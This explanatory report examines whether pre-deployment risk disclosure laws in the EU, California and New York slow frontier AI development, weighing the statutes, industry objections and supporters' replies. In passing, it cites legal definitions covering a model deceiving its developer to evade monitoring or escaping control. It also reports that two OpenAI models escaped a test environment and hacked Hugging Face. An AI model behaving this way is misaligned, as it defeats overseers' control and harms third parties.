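# Does pre-deployment risk disclosure law slow frontier AI development? Evidence and arguments from the EU, California and New York

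## What the three laws require before release, and what slowing would mean

Pre-deployment risk disclosure laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to describe the models' dangers in writing and to publish that description or send it to a regulator around the time of release. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026 and applies to developers from 1 January 2027.

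All three laws identify the models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them, which is easier to measure than what a model can do. The American laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations, such as additions). The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. These thresholds are meant to cover the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

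California and New York both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

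Industry groups lobbied against such bills, arguing that they would delay models and drive investment away. Supporters answer that the laws codify what the leading companies already do, and some safety advocates think the laws are too weak to slow anything. Much of the disagreement is over what a developer must have finished by the time it releases a model, and what would count as slowing.

### California's SB 53

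California turned to disclosure after a stricter bill failed. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened a working group to draft a policy framework for frontier models. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts this history. When the analysis was written, the successor bill had passed the state Senate 37 to 0.

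AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the full text of *California SB 53* (2025). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The operations counted toward the frontier-model threshold include the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (later rounds of training that adjust a model's behaviour) by the developer, so a model can cross the threshold after its first version is trained.

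A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The statute lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model capable of catastrophic harm, the safeguards that apply when a model crosses one, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters). The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

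The legislature set no capability threshold of its own, specified no tests and fixed no minimum time for testing. A developer's legal duty is therefore only as demanding as the framework it writes. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller frontier developer's report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and kinds of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow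 its framework. A system card containing this information satisfies the law, so companies that already publish system cards don't need to write a separate report.

The report's deadline depends on the meaning of "deploy", which is to make the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders the model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. A preview for a few paying customers presumably does, so the report would be due by the preview rather than the later general launch. Developers have discretion over modified models, since each framework must set out how the company decides whether a new version differs enough from the old one to need a new report.

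Other duties apply whether or not a developer is releasing a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

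The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test meant to provoke it and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

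Developers must publish the framework and the transparency report, but may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymised annual report on incidents from January 2027, so no official count will be available during the law's first year.

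Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, by suing a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. A violation can be a missing document, a materially misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own framework. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also provide the basic transparency report and incident reports, but the penalty clause does not cover them. The maximum penalty for one violation is just under 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the clause covers.

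### New York's RAISE Act, before and after its rewriting

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did more than require disclosure. Its main restriction, according to the law firm Hunton's memo *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, was a prohibition on frontier models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban is easy to overlook in the bill itself, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, because it appears under a heading about transparency requirements. The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, or a smaller model that a developer had derived from such a model by knowledge distillation (training on a larger model's output) at a computing cost above $5 million.

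According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), the developer would first adopt a written safety and security protocol, then put safeguards in place, and then refrain from deploying the model if deployment would still create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill put no number on "unreasonable", but it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists a further duty to test whether someone could use the model to build another frontier model in a way that would raise the risk.

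A developer under that bill would still have judged its own model, without needing an official's approval in advance. But it would have had to apply the legislature's standard, and a court could later have found that it judged wrongly. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the fines for that were up to $10 million for a first offence and up to $30 million for later ones.

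Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, having agreed with lawmakers that they would amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the amendment came before the legislature in January 2026 and passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amending bill, S 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repeals the entire earlier article and replaces it with text that follows California's law almost clause by clause. It removes the unreasonable-risk test, cuts the fines to a tenth of what they were, and moves the start date from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027.

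From that date a large frontier developer, defined as in California, must publish and comply with a safety framework covering the same ten subjects. It must also publish a transparency report with the same contents before or at deployment, and a system card can again serve as this report. New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California's must describe how the developer approaches it. These small differences in wording may matter to lawyers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model.

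New York is stricter than California on incident reporting and penalties. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one has, so it cannot wait for its investigation to finish. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, again only from large frontier developers.

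New York also requires companies to send the state quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, but they need the regulator's agreement to follow a different schedule. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current guidance sets the deadline 30 days after each calendar quarter ends.

New York's regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It made its first full-time hire, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT's registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, the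 attorney general announced an enforcement unit for AI.

New York's registration requirement has no counterpart in SB 53. Under section 1428 of the New York State Senate text, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change or the model is transferred. The statement need not describe what a particular model can do, and although the requirement resembles a licence, the statute gives DIGIT no power to refuse a complete filing. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.

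DIGIT can also write rules, and the statute allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies send it their safety frameworks. New York could therefore come to require more paperwork, but the rulemaking section does not mention a power to approve models. The new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review company frameworks, according to the payments news site The Paypers, but has no stated role in release decisions.

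### The European Union's rules

The AI Act's top class is "general-purpose models with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training used more than 10^25 operations. There is no revenue test. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The duties fall on the provider, the company that places the model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered.

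Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Companies budget their computing before a training run begins, so this duty can arise well before release. In its notification, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The article sets no waiting period before release, even if the Commission has not yet replied.

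Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size. Providers must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model and its hardware, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Because the Act itself imposes the duty to mitigate, a company that follows its own framework fully could still be in breach if that framework is weak. The California and New York statutes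 differ in kind, since a company breaks them by departing from the framework it wrote for itself.

The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55. Most of the large American developers signed. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means.

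Under the safety chapter, signatories write a safety framework that includes criteria for how much risk is acceptable, and they commit to proceeding with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by those criteria. For each model they prepare a Model Report containing a description of the model, the reasons for proceeding, the record of risk assessment and mitigation, and any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. However, a signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The most detailed risk document in any of the three systems can therefore reach the AI Office after the model is publicly available.

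Very little of the EU material is public by default. The training-content summary and the Commission's list of models with systemic risk are public. Signatories also publish a shortened framework and Model Report, but only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. The full versions go to the AI Office, as do notifications and incident reports, and the company keeps the technical documentation until an authority requests it. In California and New York, companies publish the release documents on their websites, and only information about incidents and internal use is kept from the public. Outsiders can therefore check whether a report required by SB 53 was ready on release day, but they mostly cannot do this for EU reports.

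These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and call on a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far more than California's $1 million.

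### Whether anyone must approve a release

| Law and starting date | Who carries the full duties | What must be ready by release | Incident reports | Maximum fine | Approval or waiting period before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: 1 January 2026 | Large frontier developers (10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million) | Public safety framework and public transparency report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | $1 million per violation | Neither |
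| New York, RAISE Act as amended: 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, defined as in California | The same two documents, and a current disclosure statement on file | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Neither; the company must have registered, but the state does not review the model |
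| EU, AI Act: duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | Evaluation, mitigation and technical documentation; for Code signatories, a safety framework and a Model Report to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Neither; the Commission can call for restriction or withdrawal |

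None of the three AI laws requires official approval before release, which is the point in the last column that people most often get wrong. No official has to read a transparency report or a Model Report before launch, and no minimum number of days has to pass between filing and release, so a developer can publish its report and its model at the same time. By contrast, a drug company in the United States cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it, and the delay is easy to measure because it is the time the agency takes.

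These laws have no approval step, so arguments that treat them as licensing schemes misread the texts. Such arguments would also have been wrong about the June 2025 New York bill, though less badly. The laws could still cause delay, but it would have to arise inside the company. The tests behind the summaries may take longer than the company would otherwise have allowed, or lawyers may want another week to review a document that now carries liability for misleading statements. A framework that has become binding may forbid a release the company would once have allowed. In Europe, a company may also hold a model back because it fears what the Commission might do afterwards. Reading the statutes can't establish whether any of this happens.

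### What "slowing" can mean

Saying that a law slowed something means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the law, which social scientists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because each model is released only once, so every such claim relies on a substitute: the same company's earlier releases, a market where the law does not apply, a developer just below the threshold, or the accounts of the people who made the decision. How good the substitute is depends on the kind of slowing, and people in this dispute use the word in at least four senses.

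The simplest form of slowing is a release delay, where a model comes out everywhere later than it would have without the law. Suppose a developer finishes training on 1 March and then runs safety tests until 12 April, which it would have done anyway. The law adds two weeks of writing and legal review, until 26 April. If the product and servers won't be ready until 1 May, the release delay is zero, even though the law added two weeks of work. If they were ready on 15 April, the delay is 11 days. Compliance hours therefore don't measure delay, and neither does the time between the end of training and the launch, most of which would have passed without the law.

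A company may hold back a model after a bad test result because its framework now has legal force, or because the result would have worried it just as much in 2023, before any of the three laws applied. The delay would look the same either way, so only evidence of the company's reasons can show whether the law caused it.

A regional delay is the time between a model's release in the United States and its release in another market, here the EU. It is the easiest of the four to observe, because both dates are public, and therefore the easiest to over-interpret. Privacy law, competition law, translation or a shortage of servers could each delay a European launch even without the AI Act. The Act causes only the part of the gap that would vanish without it. The measure can also miss an effect completely. If a company holds its American launch until its European paperwork is ready, release is delayed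 in both markets but there is no regional delay. California has also had a disclosure law since January 2026, so a transatlantic gap after that date reflects a comparison between the EU's rules and California's, rather than between the EU's rules and none.

Slower research and training inside a company might not show up in its release dates. Evaluations use staff and computing time that could have gone into the next model. Both state laws also require a developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model extensively in-house. Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, so limiting that use could delay later models even when the current one ships on schedule. Outsiders can see little of this because the summaries of internal-use risk are confidential. To measure any slowdown, they would also need to know how many evaluators the company would have employed without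 the law. The law could even speed up development if a safeguard it made binding prevented an accident that would have stopped work for weeks.

The claim that investment has moved elsewhere is the furthest from what the statutes require and the hardest to test. Spending that grew by 70% might have grown by 80% without the laws, and a fall could be due to interest rates, electricity or chip supply. The scope of the laws gives some reason to doubt that they cause relocation in particular. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and the EU's covers any provider that places a model on its market. SB 53 defines a developer without regard to where the company is based. A developer that moved its offices but kept its customers would keep its duties, at least under the New York and EU rules. To escape them it would have to leave the market,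 which costs far more than writing a report. If investors do react, it is more likely because they fear stricter laws in the future.

Timing complicates all four comparisons because companies can change their behavior before a law takes effect. The duties in New York's RAISE Act did not apply in 2026, so any effect the act had by the end of that year came from companies preparing for it. Several leading developers also published their first safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, while governments were openly discussing regulation. If they did so partly because they expected a law, a comparison of releases before and after January 2026 would count that early effect as ordinary industry practice.

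## The case that disclosure law slows development

Trade associations and AI companies first made most of the arguments against disclosure law in 2024, when they opposed California's SB 1047, a much stricter bill. They repeated many of them in 2025 while the legislature was considering SB 53. Some still apply to a law that mainly requires reports, but others concerned parts of SB 1047 that California left out of SB 53.

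### Where the argument began

SB 1047 would have regulated training as well as release. A developer would have needed a safety protocol before it began training, the ability to shut the model down, and an outside auditor. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer whose model caused harm could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for repeat offences. If the computing had cost $500 million, the maximum fine would have been $50 million, or $150 million for a repeat offence. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

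Industry groups aimed most of their letters at these provisions. On 11 March 2024 Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade association, told a state senate committee that the bill would "limit competition and slow innovation". Two weeks later a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, CalChamber (2024), objected that developers would have to determine that a model was safe before training it, and warned that the bill would add confusion to already fragmenting AI rules. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work, while NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups complained that some of the requirements went further than the EU's AI Act. On 6 September CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom for a veto, citing "unrealistic guarantees", liability regardless of fault, the customer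 checks and the shutdown requirement.

The worry about delay in the 2024 letters was reasonable. If a developer must show that a model is safe before training it, and nobody knows how to do that, the training may never start. But neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act imposes this requirement, so the letters are poor evidence that either law causes delay. Their complaints about competition and inconsistent rules still apply, since reporting duties alone could cause both problems.

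### Industry's response to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Opposition to SB 53 was milder. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless amended, and the legislature then amended it substantially. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version required yearly outside audits from 2030 and public reports on risks from internal use, and it let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. By September legislators had dropped the audits and the attorney general's power, made the internal-use reports confidential, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions since these last changes, so some of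 the recorded opposition may be to an earlier version of the bill.

Similarly, New York legislators removed a requirement for third-party evaluation from the original RAISE bill after it met fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Some critics objected even to the lighter versions of the laws. Around the time California enacted SB 53, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that it put startups at a disadvantage. He wanted states to police harmful uses of AI through consumer protection law rather than regulate its development.

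OpenAI's position has changed the most. On 11 August 2025, its chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The letter does not name SB 53, and its complaint is about duplication. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the EU Code, which requires more risk documentation than SB 53, so it is unlikely to have objected to disclosure itself.

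A year later, on 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation. On 9 September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported. However, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company backed SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it.

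Meta's position on SB 53 is less clear. NBC News' *California bill regulating top AI companies signed into law* describes earlier "soft support" from the company, but Government Technology lists Meta among the bill's most vocal opponents. After Newsom signed the bill, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step" in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. But in 2025 Meta had also announced a political fund to fight AI legislation, and its vice president Brian Rice said then that California's regulatory environment could "stifle innovation" and "block AI progress". Perhaps Meta could accept SB 53 but worried about the legislation that might follow.

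### Meta's refusal of the EU Code

On 4 February 2025, while experts were still drafting Europe's AI Code of Practice, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called it "unworkable and infeasible" and said it put unnecessary hurdles in the way of Western open-source models, as Stieffatre (2025) reported in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*. Google's Kent Walker called the draft a "step in the wrong direction", according to Nover, in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*.

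On 18 July 2025, after the Commission had published the final text, Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign. He said the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces his prediction that this overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and stunt European companies that build on them. Kaplan also pointed to European companies with similar concerns. TipRanks reports that 44 large companies, including Siemens, Airbus and SAP, had asked the Commission earlier that month to "Stop the Clock".

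I expect uncertainty to delay launches more than Kaplan's other reason, the Code's extra measures. A company that doesn't know whether its evaluations will satisfy the AI Office may keep testing or launch elsewhere first, even if the office would have accepted the evaluations it had. But refusing to sign doesn't remove that uncertainty, because Meta still has to work out its own way to comply (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). Meta could also have signed only some of the Code's chapters. If the extra measures were the cause of delays, signatories should take longer than Meta to bring models to Europe after launching them in America.

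Meta has not reversed this decision. According to PPC Land, it signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content shortly before August 2026.

### How a duty to report could cost time

Disclosure most directly burdens developers by requiring staff to gather and write up test results, and lawyers and executives to approve the text. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI-control company AI Squared, said that "teams, technology, internal policies, committees to review them" all slow development (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Kimura was discussing the stronger law that OpenAI had just proposed, but the reasoning applies on a smaller scale to any report.

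He also argued that compliance costs protect established companies from newer ones. OpenAI (2025) had made a similar point on 12 August 2025, writing that large firms can absorb such costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". The objection is weak against SB 53 as enacted, which requires little of smaller developers, but stronger against the EU's rules, which have no revenue test.

If disclosure paperwork seriously slowed development, developers would have to hold finished models until the reports were written, and the delays would be longest at companies that had never published system cards. Developers would also release fewer intermediate versions, since combining two updates would mean writing one report instead of two.

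Liability for misleading statements could slow the writing further if lawyers have to check claims that researchers used to publish without legal review. Opponents won an exemption in the final law for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which the July 2025 version lacked. If companies strongly feared liability, system cards published since January 2026 should contain fewer precise claims and more hedging than earlier ones. But the easiest way to avoid a false statement is to say less, which takes no extra time, so liability may well make reports worse without delaying models.

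Developers may also worry about exposing trade secrets. A detailed risk report can show competitors how a company tests its models. The earlier draft of SB 53 would have required public reports on internal use, which could have revealed what an unreleased model could do. The final law's confidentiality and redaction rules reduce that risk. If exposure were still a problem, we would expect to see heavy redaction, disputes with regulators over it, and rivals adopting a company's methods soon after publication. Even then, the effect on the whole industry would be unclear, because the companies that copied those methods would develop faster.

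In 2025 OpenAI objected mainly to the number of different regimes. In a post of 12 August, it warned that a patchwork of state rules, drawn from some 1,000 bills then before legislatures, "could slow innovation without improving safety". CSIS notes that the EU's rules also cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, so an assessment written for California won't cover everything the EU requires. By 15 July 2026 Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, supported the core of the state laws but still warned that a patchwork would divert developers' staff and money from safety work. If he is right, we should see compliance teams grow with each new jurisdiction, and companies write several reports on the same model and hold its release until the last one is ready. This is less likely for California and New York, whose laws closely match.

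A more speculative fear is that disclosure requirements will grow into approval requirements, even if the present laws impose no burden. Once a state has a legal definition of a frontier model and an office with staff to read reports, legislators need only a short amendment to add mandatory tests or a power to block a release. In a July 2026 article, Lehane warns of such "mission creep" and argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

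There is some evidence that disclosure laws are followed by more demanding ones. California and New York both dropped compulsory outside audits, but Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which requires them. By September 2026 California's legislature had passed two further bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent AI assessors and auditors. More demanding duties could slow research. In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI said strengthening its security had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". No disclosure law caused those delays, but OpenAI then asked California to require monitoring that would extend some of the same work to its competitors.

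However, legislation has also moved away from stricter rules. New York's legislature replaced a ban on unreasonably risky models with a reporting law, and none of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan revives SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The pressure for stricter rules in 2026 followed the escapes and a jump in model capabilities, and it would probably have arisen without SB 53, whose reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Strong regulatory creep would involve a series of amendments, each bringing the law closer to requiring official approval, with companies building review processes before any law required them.

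Another concern is that capital and talent will leave. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI warned against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation" that would leave the state lagging behind others. The comparison is relevant because CEQA is also largely a disclosure law. It requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects and publish the findings before approving it. Opponents of housing have used it to delay construction by suing over the adequacy of these studies. SB 53 lacks the features that made this possible, since it requires no official approval that a lawsuit could delay, and only the attorney general can sue over a report.

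OpenAI also claimed in 2024 that companies would leave California over SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, replied in a statement reproduced by the Longterm Wiki that SB 1047 applied to companies doing business in the state wherever they were based. He added that the industry had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and that companies had not left. If the laws are driving companies out, covered developers should be moving staff and investment out of California, New York and the EU faster than technology companies the laws don't cover, and investors should be citing the laws as a reason.

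The last argument, which Lehane made in a 2025 letter, is that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit from inconsistent rules that burdened their American competitors. This adds no new source of delay, because Chinese developers gain only if one of the other mechanisms slows American ones first, but it makes even a short delay matter more. If this were happening, the American lead should have shrunk faster after the laws took effect, and delayed American releases should explain the change better than chip supply or the copying of American models does. By August 2026 Lehane was drawing a different lesson from Chinese progress. According to The Next Web, he cited open models only months behind the frontier, many of them Chinese, as a reason the United States needs superior models, while also calling for a national safety law with a way to pause development.

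### The federal case against state laws

The Trump administration applied the argument that regulation slows development to state AI laws in general. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. That year Congress also debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. California House Democrats protested that the moratorium would "decimate" their state's work, and Congress dropped the moratorium from the bill.

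In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to CSIS, the order creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlines limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so it affects them only if judges rule against those laws or states back down. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

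The administration has been less consistent about government review. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. White House officials who thought state reporting rules too burdensome then spent a few weeks considering whether the government should review the most capable models before release. That would have been a bigger step than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and much closer to licensing. The order the White House issued in June made government access to models before release voluntary.

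Congress had still not passed a national law by September 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed a federal framework by July, and Lehane called the proposal a productive step. In August, however, The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked, and Lehane did not expect a national law until early 2027, under a new Congress. In a September article, he urged members to act before they adjourned and said that states should keep legislating until Congress acted.

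A federal law that overrode the state laws would help test whether state reporting duties delay model releases. If they do, releases should speed up once those duties end, unless the federal law imposes its own. The prospect of preemption also makes the 2026 record harder to interpret, because a company that expected Congress or the courts to remove these laws had less reason to hire compliance staff or redesign its release process. A small effect that year could therefore partly reflect doubt about whether the laws would last.

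## The case that disclosure law costs developers little time

Supporters argue that the laws cause very little delay. The largest developers were already testing their models for catastrophic risks and publishing the results, so a law requiring this should barely change their launch dates.

Both governors presented their laws as light burdens on developers. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), described SB 53 as "commonsense guardrails" that would let innovation continue. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote Hochul's objection that the RAISE bill that reached her desk would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough specificity. After lawmakers agreed to narrow it, she praised it for creating a "unified benchmark" with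 California, according to her press release, which EIN Presswire carried as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, said in the same release that it went beyond SB 53 in significant ways. Both descriptions can be true, since New York's additions mostly concern incidents and registration rather than the documents due at release.

The promises companies made before either state passed a law are better evidence for the supporters than statements by governors, who say such things about most bills they sign.

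### What developers had already promised

Twenty leading AI companies eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges from a May 2024 summit in Seoul. CSIS compared these pledges with eight other texts, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the safety chapter of the EU Code. It found four duties common to all nine: to write a safety framework, to publish it at least in part, to assess a model's risks and to reduce them. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made such commitments and that SB 53 would codify them (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

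The system card is the precedent for the transparency report on each new model. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, arguing that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did. It gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. Other writers are more cautious. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* refers to practices that major companies "already claim to follow", and Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, attributes them to only "a few" developers. The argument applies only to companies that actually followed the practice, so it matters a good deal whether many or only a few did.

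Outside graders have given AI companies low marks for safety. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as help with bioterrorism. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its best performer 34%. These groups mark strictly, and a firm may run tests that it doesn't report. Still, the scores suggest that some companies had fewer safety practices to codify than Anthropic's statement implies. That may not mean much extra work for them, because under SB 53 a company with a limited safety program can write a similarly limited framework and follow it.

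SB 53 and the final RAISE Act also leave out the Seoul pledge most likely to delay a launch, which was to withhold a model whose risks the signatory judged unacceptable. A developer is bound to do this only if its own framework says so. Most of what the two laws add to the Seoul pledges, such as incident reporting and California's whistleblower protections, doesn't have to be done before a release.

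The EU's Code fits the argument less well. CSIS cites researchers at Oxford who compared the Code's safety measures with companies' published frameworks in 2025 and found a great deal of overlap. But the Code also requires outside evaluation of a model, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Companies protested that the AI Act itself contains no such duty. Hiring evaluators, giving them access and waiting for their results would add time before launch for a company that used to test in-house.

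### Documents instead of permission

Even a new document need not delay a model much if nobody has to approve it. California deliberately chose not to require approval. Newsom's working group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill, but proposed that policy follow the principle "trust but verify".

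*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the basis for those practices. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, but SB 53 doesn't make companies delay a launch for those checks.

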